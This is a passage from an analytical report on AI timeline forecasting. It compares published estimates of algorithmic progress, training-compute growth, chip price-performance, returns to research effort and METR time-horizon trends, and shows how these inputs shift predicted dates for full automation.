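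The 3-fold and 1.5-fold estimates conflict more directly, at least when a forecaster applies them to the future. Both concern pre-training over overlapping periods. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the 3-fold rate came from a switch that developers can't make again.

The 1.5-fold and 6-fold figures are also hard to reconcile. Better data and later training would have to supply the remaining 4-fold gain every year, but Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of no more than 3-fold for the total gain from data. Progress may have sped up after 2023, when developers began training models to reason, but then the 2012 to 2023 average would also be a poor guide.

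Even estimates that match may not support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* lists three estimates close to 3-fold a year. One is the eight-month halving. Another comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He adjusted upwards from a 2020 figure of 1.68-fold, the rate implied by the 16-month halving for image classifiers. The third, from another study by Gundlach and colleagues, measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

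The same post describes a check based on nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, so the cost halved every nine months. The post attributes 6-fold of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware and guesses that better data contributed another 8-fold. The full saving looks like another confirmation of Ho and colleagues' estimate, but removing the hardware contribution leaves a gain of about 1.9-fold a year, and removing the data contribution as well leaves about 1.4-fold.

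### One arrival date at four rates

The table below shows how these differences affect a forecast based on *GATE*'s default values. Under those defaults, the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 10.8 orders of magnitude short of the requirement for full automation. The table assumes that physical training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, a rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. It uses the simple formula, not a run of *GATE* itself.

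| Algorithmic gain per year | No software limit | Software limit of 1e4 | No limit, requirement corrected for 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Late 2036 | Late 2036 | Early 2035 |
| 3-fold | Late 2034 | Early 2036 | Autumn 2032 |
| 6-fold | Late 2032 | Early 2036 | End of 2029 |
| 16-fold | Late 2030 | Early 2036 | Mid-2027 |

With no limit on software, raising the gain from 2-fold to 16-fold brings the date forward by six years. A 1.5-fold gain would put the date in autumn 2038.

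With *GATE*'s default limit, the three faster rates all give the same date, so it makes no difference here whether algorithms improve 3-fold or 16-fold a year. Software progress reaches the limit before the training run meets the requirement, and after that only physical compute matters. (In *GATE* itself, progress slows gradually as it approaches the limit.) Raising the limit to 1e5 would move the date to mid-2034 for the two fastest rates.

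The last column adds the five years of algorithmic progress missing from *GATE*'s requirement. This correction depends on the same disputed rate. It is a factor of almost 8,000 at 6-fold a year, compared with about 240 at 3-fold. An error in the rate therefore affects both the gap remaining in 2025 and how quickly developers close it. The 16-fold entry is only an illustration, because the catch-up rate it uses is recent and doesn't describe these years and models.

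All the columns also depend on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. That assumption fails if future innovations behave like the Transformer. In the extreme case where a 3-fold yearly algorithmic gain came entirely from 4.1-fold growth in compute, slowing that growth to 2-fold would cut the gain to 1.7-fold. Closing the gap would then take about 20 years, rather than the 14 calculated by treating the two rates as independent.

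## Trends in training compute, chip prices and spending

The arrival dates at the end of the last section assumed that physical training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Published estimates of this growth rate have ranged from under 1.4-fold to more than tenfold a year, depending on which models and years the researchers included. Forecasters still usually treat physical compute as the more reliable half of effective compute, because the chips and days used in a training run can be counted.

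### Fits to training compute

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who later co-wrote the image-classifier study, published the first influential estimate of how fast training compute was growing. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, they found that the compute used for the best-known results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. They expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

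Training compute could not have kept growing tenfold a year for long. One source estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost a few million dollars, and that the world's yearly hardware budget was $1 trillion. If that growth had continued while chips delivered a third more compute per dollar each year, the cost of hardware for the largest runs would have risen from $5 million in 2018 to nearly $7 trillion in 2025.

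Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models in 2021 and concluded that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, explained both results with a larger dataset of 123 systems. They argued that from late 2015 a few rich companies began training models 10 to 100 times larger than everyone else's. A single trend line that starts with ordinary models and ends with AlphaGo Zero is too steep, and one that starts at AlphaGo Zero is too flat, so they fitted the two groups separately.

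| Fit | Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | About 10-fold |
| Lyzhov | The same plus seven newer models, result for 2018 to 2020 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 72 systems, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 16 systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
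| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable and frontier models | 5 to 6 months | 4- to 5-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The growth rate for ordinary models predicted the largest known training run of 2025 better than the 2.3-fold annual rate for the largest models, which a forecaster in 2022 who cared about the most powerful systems would naturally have picked. GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP in 2020. Five years of growth from there gives about 2e25 FLOP at the 2.3-fold rate and 4.4e26 at the rate for ordinary models. The largest known run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slower rate might be noise and that they had sorted models into the two groups partly by intuition. When they looked only at record-setting models, growth was equally fast before and after 2015.

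In 2024 Epoch AI recommended that forecasts assume training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year as a baseline, before any adjustment for bottlenecks. By July 2026 its estimate was 5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That range is narrow compared with those for algorithmic progress.

### One database behind several fits

The later fits use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of the researchers behind the 2022 study later built Epoch AI's database, which had grown to over 3,000 models by September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Each new fit adds recent models to many of the old ones and keeps any errors in the old estimates.

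Estimates of training compute are good for older systems. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the number of operations in a network by the number of examples processed during training. When a paper gave too little detail, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, and assumed the chips did useful work about a third of the time. The two methods agree within 10% for AlexNet, and OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three overall.

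Developers now keep most of these details secret, so Epoch AI estimates training compute indirectly. For Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, it combined an estimate based on what was known about the training hardware with one inferred from benchmark scores using the usual relationship between scores and training compute. *GATE* uses the resulting figure, 5e25 FLOP, as its starting point.

If a better algorithm raises a model's score without extra compute, the benchmark method will still attribute some of the improvement to compute. Anyone who uses the database to separate compute growth from algorithmic progress will therefore overestimate the first and underestimate the second. A forecast that needs only the product of the two is less affected, because the errors partly cancel.

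An isolated error has a modest effect on the estimated growth rate. If recent estimates were all double the true values and those from five years earlier were right, true growth would be 3.9-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. But the same error would affect John Crox's update of the Takeoff Speeds model, Scott Alexander's verdict on Bio Anchors and *GATE*'s starting point, although they use the data in different ways.

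### What a dollar buys

Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. *GATE* starts with hardware efficiency growing at a continuous rate of 27.5% a year, which is also a doubling every 2.5 years. The entry gives no source for that rate, so it's unclear whether it was borrowed or matches by coincidence.

Measured trends in chip performance per dollar mostly agree. An Epoch AI fit to leading graphics chips (GPUs) found growth of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling every three years. A later figure on Epoch AI's website was 35% a year, a doubling every 2.3 years. Over a decade, these rates give a 10-fold to 20-fold gain.

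In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They spread the price of the chips over their useful life and added energy and staff. Multiplying this growth by Cotra's rate of chip improvement implies that compute should grow 3.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI measures 4- to 5-fold. Crox noticed the same mismatch and used a range of 35% to 60% a year for hardware.

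Part of the difference may come from developers' move to less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. A price trend fitted at fixed precision leaves out that gain. A forecaster who multiplies the separate trends and one who extrapolates compute directly can both cite Epoch AI and reach ten-year forecasts that differ by a factor of about thirty.

| Model | Growth in spending or physical compute | Chip price-performance |
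|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | $1 billion for the costliest run by 2025, then slower growth | Doubles every 2.5 years |
| Takeoff Speeds model | Physical compute grows about 2-fold a year at first | Depends on research investment |
| Crox's update | Epoch AI's 4- to 5-fold a year | Epoch AI's 35% a year, or up to 60% |
| *GATE* | A planner chooses investment, starting from Epoch AI's 5e25 FLOP | Starts at 27.5% a year |

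### A physical limit used twice

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule CMOS chips, the standard kind of silicon chip, could ever perform. Counting the energy lost in both the wires and the logic, they arrived at 4.7e15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of ten.

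*GATE* uses this number to set two ceilings, one on hardware efficiency and one on how much computation the whole world can do without overheating the planet. For the first, Epoch AI followed a procedure from Davidson and multiplied the number by the energy a dollar would buy if electricity cost a tenth as much as today. Spreading the result over ten years gives 1e23 FLOP a year per dollar, compared with 1e18 for a current chip. For the second, Epoch AI multiplied the same number by 1% of the energy the Earth gives off in a year and got 2e38 FLOP a year.

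The first calculation seems to mix two levels of numerical precision. Epoch AI notes that the limit falls to about 3e14 operations per joule at 16-bit precision, but it uses the 4-bit limit. Its starting value comes from the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1e15 FLOP/s. Using 16-bit figures for both would make the ceiling about ten times lower.

An error in the chip limit would affect both ceilings and could change how large the AI economy eventually becomes, but it would barely move the date of full automation. *GATE* slows hardware progress gradually as it nears the first ceiling. If the underlying rate stays at 27.5%, hardware improves 11.5-fold in ten years with the published ceiling and 10.8-fold with one ten times lower. The second ceiling is even further away, at more than half a million times the 3e32 physical FLOP that *GATE*'s default requirement implies.

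### How the spending forecasts turned out

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that Cotra and Davidson came close on both spending and price but ignored the growing length of training runs. Cotra deserves this credit. She expected the cost of the most expensive run to rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues later measured.

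Cotra's forecast of the level of spending was also about right. An H100 at one-third utilization performs roughly 1e22 FLOP a year, so Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would take 50,000 chip-years. At $40,000 a chip and 30% depreciation a year, both figures from *GATE*, that is $600 million before electricity, networking and staff. The superforecasters in the tournament on existential risks, held two years after Cotra's report, were much less accurate. Even the most aggressive version of their combined estimate put the most expensive run of 2025 at about $70 million.

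Davidson's simulation deserves less credit, since its early growth of about 2-fold a year in physical compute is less than half the measured rate.

The criticism about run length depends on what "spending" means. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2020 to this. (On a logarithmic scale, 1.4-fold is nearer a fifth of the 4.8-fold total it reports, so the two figures don't quite agree.) Run length is a separate factor only if "spending" means the price of the cluster. Cotra forecast the cost of a whole run, and using the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much, so her spending forecast already allowed for longer runs, at least in principle.

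The length of training runs matters for future growth in training compute because developers can't keep making runs longer. Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions, since a developer who waits can use better chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 4.8-fold a year to 3.4-fold, or to about 2.8-fold if longer runs supplied a third of it. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. Adding chips is already the largest single source of growth in Epoch AI's breakdown, at 40% of the total for the ten largest models and 48% for the five largest.

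### The trend since 2025

In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more effort into later stages of training, where it could get large improvements with less compute. A drop between flagship models was unusual when training compute was growing 5-fold a year, but one company's choice doesn't necessarily change that trend.

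The public evidence hasn't improved much since. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. If training compute had grown 5-fold over that year, the largest run would have used about 2.5e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the 5-fold rate. This is consistent with the missing year of records, because one year has little effect on a fit that starts in 2020. For the same reason, the fit is weak evidence about 2026.

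Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If those chips were busy a third of the time, a training run of 2.5e27 FLOP would use 15% of the compute they could provide in a year. It is less clear whether any developer used that much compute on one model. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu reported in March 2026, in an article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on compute for research and development. A developer could therefore double its total compute without training a larger model, or train a much larger model with the chips it already has.

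Chip production gives a better idea of how long 5-fold growth could last. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Sales surged in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but since 2024 the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. Training runs that kept growing 5-fold a year would then need twice the share of that capacity each year, and ten times their starting share after a little more than three years.

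Davidson built this slowdown into his model. His rates are 0.7 orders of magnitude a year before the slowdown and 0.4 after it. They equal Epoch AI's figures for training compute and chip sales, respectively, but only by coincidence, because his rates include algorithmic progress and Epoch AI's don't.

### What one slowdown does to several forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, analyze how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. They assume that horizons depend on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates since 2019. Under the paper's assumptions, this implies that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

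In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay increases from four years to seven because more of the required progress falls in the period of slower growth.

Their result also gives a rule for other forecasts. Suppose physical compute grows 5-fold a year until the start of 2028 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, in line with chip sales. On a log scale, the new growth rate is 57% of the old one. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the time remaining at the start of 2028 becomes 1.76 times as long in every forecast that extrapolates effective compute, whatever training requirement it assumes. The last column below shows the milder case, in which algorithms keep improving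 3-fold a year.

| Forecast with no slowdown | Algorithms slow with compute | Algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | Mid-2031 | Autumn 2030 |
| Start of 2034 | Mid-2038 | Early 2036 |
| Start of 2040 | Early 2049 | Early 2044 |

All the dates move later, and the distant ones move most. In the first case, forecasts of 2030 and 2034 end up seven years apart instead of four. A shared error can therefore bring forecasts closer together than they would be if everyone corrected it.

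Extrapolations of time horizons also belong in this table, although they contain no FLOP figure. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a date from METR's trend and one from a compute model are not fully separate lines of evidence, because both depend on compute continuing to grow as it has.

The accuracy of these estimates is uncertain. The paper tests the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with the same methods. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and models reach week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two. Allowing for human researchers as well as compute changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45%.

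The most important assumption is that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic research. This rules out a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems doing software research alone. If AI systems can do that research without a matching increase in compute, the delays shrink, and could mostly disappear for milestones reached after the acceleration starts.

The table also overstates the effect on models that already include a slowdown. Crox's central scenario has compute growth falling to 2.5-fold a year by 2030, and *GATE* makes rapid expansion of chip production increasingly expensive. Applying the full delay to either would count the same bottleneck twice.

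## Estimates of the returns to research effort

In takeoff models, AI helps to improve the software it runs on. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The models represent this as the return to research effort, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Few people have tried to measure it, and the best data come from a chess engine.

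### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Applied to software, it is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is research effort, and θ is a constant that modellers set to match the current growth rate. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.4, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 32%, which could happen because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If φ is 0.32, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 20% if effort stays the same.

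The return is r = λ/φ. When effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − φ)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − φ). If λ is larger than φ, so that r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time, though real software would reach some limit first. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

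### Chess engines, solvers and image classifiers

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the return for the US economy, the open-source chess engine Stockfish and four other kinds of software. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This works well when both have grown steadily for a long time, but it can't separate λ from φ.

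Estimating the exponents separately requires data in which research effort and efficiency don't simply rise together. US productivity and research effort rose so closely together between 1948 and 2014 that the 67 yearly values contain about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent values would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity.

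Stockfish has much better data. Its developers test changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, which records the number of tests completed each day. Erdil and colleagues used this number as their measure of effort. To measure efficiency, they converted the engine's gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into the increase in computer speed that would produce the same gains. This gave them 255 data points over about a decade, in which effort and efficiency were much less closely correlated than in the US data.

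The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for φ, which give a return of 0.83. That is below 1, but the standard error is 0.15, so the data don't rule out a return above 1. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as much.

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing in the field. They started with a very wide range of possible returns, centred on 1, and used these figures to narrow it.

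| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median return | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the doubling time used for that estimate has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues derived it from a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

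The computer vision estimate uses the nine-month figure from Erdil and Besiroglu's own study of image classifiers. Dividing the growth rates using Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure would give a return of about 0.8 instead of 1.45. Overestimating algorithmic progress can therefore inflate the estimated return. A forecaster who uses both estimates would then overestimate the current speed of progress and AI's ability to accelerate it.

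Measuring research effort by counting authors can also make the return to human effort look too high. If researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, some of the progress came from that.

### How the estimates entered GATE

*GATE* takes its λ of about 0.4 from Stockfish, which has the best data. It takes its software return of 1.25 from the paper's results across several fields, where the data are mostly much thinner. Dividing λ by this return gives a φ of 0.32. If Epoch AI had taken both exponents from Stockfish, φ would have been 0.48 and the return would have been below 1.

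Epoch AI uses the same λ for hardware, combining it with a hardware return of 5.2, which Davidson estimated from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022, to get a φ of 0.077. It isn't obvious why chip design should respond to extra effort the way a chess engine does. Because Epoch AI calculates φ from λ and the 5.2, an error in λ wouldn't change the hardware return, but it would change how quickly chips are predicted to improve after a sudden increase in research. The 5.2 also has a weakness, since Erdil and colleagues cite Davidson's report as an example of dividing growth rates, the method that gave such a high figure for Stockfish.

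Epoch AI describes the Stockfish figure as a response to "human labor inputs", although the data are counts of computer tests. The number of tests depends partly on how many ideas developers have, but also on how much computing power they have to check them. Epoch AI then multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to convert from labour to research spending, which gives a λ of 0.14 for both hardware and software.

The text of *GATE* gives a default of 0.14, but its table of software parameters gives a default of 0.0625 and a range of 0.14 to 1, which doesn't include that default. The text calculates the low end of the range as 0.25 times 0.25, or 0.0625, so the table appears to have swapped the default and the low end.

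Epoch AI chose the constant θ so that software efficiency would initially grow 70% a year with a λ of 0.14 and research spending of $5 billion. With the table's λ of 0.0625 and the same θ and spending, it would initially grow only 12% a year.

### What a small change does

The next table compares the return estimated from Stockfish with the 1.25 used in GATE. It assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips and that the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. The figures come directly from the research equation, not from a run of GATE.

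| Doublings | Total gain | Time with a return of 0.83 | Time with a return of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 13 months | 8 months |
| 13 | 8,000-fold | 19 months | 10 months |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 37 months | 12 months |
| 40 | 1 trillion-fold | Almost 13 years | 17 months |

With a return of 1.25, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 18.5 months. With a return of 0.83, each doubling takes about 6% longer.

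The two paths differ enormously after 40 doublings but only modestly after 13, which is about where GATE's default limit of 1e4 on software efficiency would stop progress.

If λ were 1 and the returns stayed the same, 13 doublings would take about three years with a return of 0.83 and six and a half months with a return of 1.25. The low λ estimated from Stockfish therefore makes the choice of return less important in the short run.

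A return of 1 separates acceleration from fading only when the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. GATE has no separate count of AI researchers, but its planner spends part of economic output on research and more chips. Erdil and colleagues give a simpler example in which output funds capital and capital drives research. Growth then accelerates if the return r plus α is above 1, where α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α were 0.3, growth would accelerate with a return above 0.7. The Stockfish estimate is between 0.7 and 1, so it would imply acceleration in this example but fading with a fixed stock of chips.

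### Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the feedback from automated research could outweigh diminishing returns, even without more chips. It bases this on evidence about how much research effort improves AI algorithms.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then modelled how far such an acceleration might go. Besides the return, their model includes the initial speed-up from automating research, the limits to software efficiency and the diminishing benefit of adding more researchers at once. In their summary for the research organisation Forethought, they estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would.

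Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the range for the limits to software was too narrow and that widening it would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. Correcting only the estimate of returns would therefore leave another large source of uncertainty.

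They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold gain in software efficiency might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed together increase research effort only 4,000-fold. Whether the loop accelerates could therefore depend on how much the extra capability adds to research effort. The research equation leaves this out when I is just the number of researchers or tests.

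The AI Futures Model instead treats research taste separately from coding. An AI system with better taste could learn more from the same number of experiments, so research could speed up even if computing power didn't grow. This describes research more realistically, but Stockfish's test counts can't be used to estimate the effect of better taste.

### When experiments hold research back

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. If each doubling of AI labour raises total research effort by a factor of only 2^s, with s below 1, because the number of experiments doesn't grow with it, acceleration requires r × s > 1, where r is the return to research effort. If s is one half, r must be above 2. Among the median estimates from Erdil and colleagues, only the one for SAT solvers is that high.

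Developers' spending gives a rough estimate of s. If they divide their money efficiently, the share spent on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI labour took over that share, the return would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. But the share could change a great deal after automation. If experiments are hard to replace, s would fall as AI labour became abundant, so an acceleration could start and later stop.

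Direct evidence on how easily labour can replace experimental compute is weak. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, but according to Cunningham and colleagues their results were inconclusive. Another estimate is that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. That shows how heavily developers use experiments, but not how well they could manage with fewer. Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both expensive experiments and the months it takes to train a new system.

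Cunningham and colleagues note that a shortage of compute for training could also stop the loop. If future gains appear mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found many past gains did, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms that nobody has enough compute to benefit from.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of training. If two stages use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve just one of them, even reducing that stage's compute to zero would only halve the total. Software progress would speed up for a while and then slow, regardless of the initial return to research effort.

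### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself, meaning without any growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

One way to estimate the return is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3-fold a year. If research effort also grows about 3-fold a year, as this method assumes, the return is about 1. This result is independent of the Stockfish data, but it relies on the estimate from Ho and colleagues, which many other forecasts also use.

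They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the scale from Ho, Denain and colleagues. The last factor is about 6.5 on that scale, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16-point difference may not match the change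 the staff were describing.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the required gain recalculated for other estimates of this rate that they list, keeping their other numbers fixed.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Return to research | Required productivity gain per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
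| Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Anson Ho in 2026, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the 10-fold rate, the estimated 9% gain would already be enough. The switch happens at a return of about 1.8, well inside Erdil and colleagues' interval for computer vision. But the last row probably overstates the return, because it combines a recent estimate of progress with older growth rates for research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than 3-fold a year, the same progress implies a lower return.

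The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as AI becomes more useful in research. If the return stayed at 1, that gain would have to rise by about three quarters to reach their threshold.

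## METR's measurements of task length

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) bases its training requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain, and argues that benchmark trends are now the better evidence. Several other forecasters rely on the same measurements, so METR's task lengths and curve fits are now a shared input, as Carlsmith's brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s once was.

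Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and cited Cotra's Bio Anchors, with its "effective horizon length", as a forerunner. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, and she had to guess it, whereas researchers can time people on METR's tasks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password, take a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if there was no usable time.

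Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's later figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, imply a β of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours.

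Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates. The horizon was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, all the horizons would halve and the slope would stay the same. A tenfold error in every task length would move a forecast date by only 1.9 years at this rate.

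### One dataset, several doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year. The last column of the table shows when the horizon, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

| Models in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
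|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4-fold | April 2028 |
| Since 2019 | New, with old values for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold | October 2027 |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold | March 2027 |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

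The 2025 paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. The date in the top row is based on the same doubling time but is more than a year earlier, because Opus 4.6 is well above the old trend line.

A forecaster has to decide whether the faster growth since 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, suggests a median of three years to AGI at the current pace, but expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. The slower 2019 to 2025 trend has already misled a METR staff member, who recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February.

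### From the trend to an arrival date

The simplest forecast extends METR's line to the horizon an AI would need to replace programmers. One of the two versions of the timelines model published with AI 2027 did this, with two main additions. It accounted for AI speeding up AI research along the way, and it allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

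That second choice moved the forecast by 20 months. With the team's median values for everything else, the model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential.

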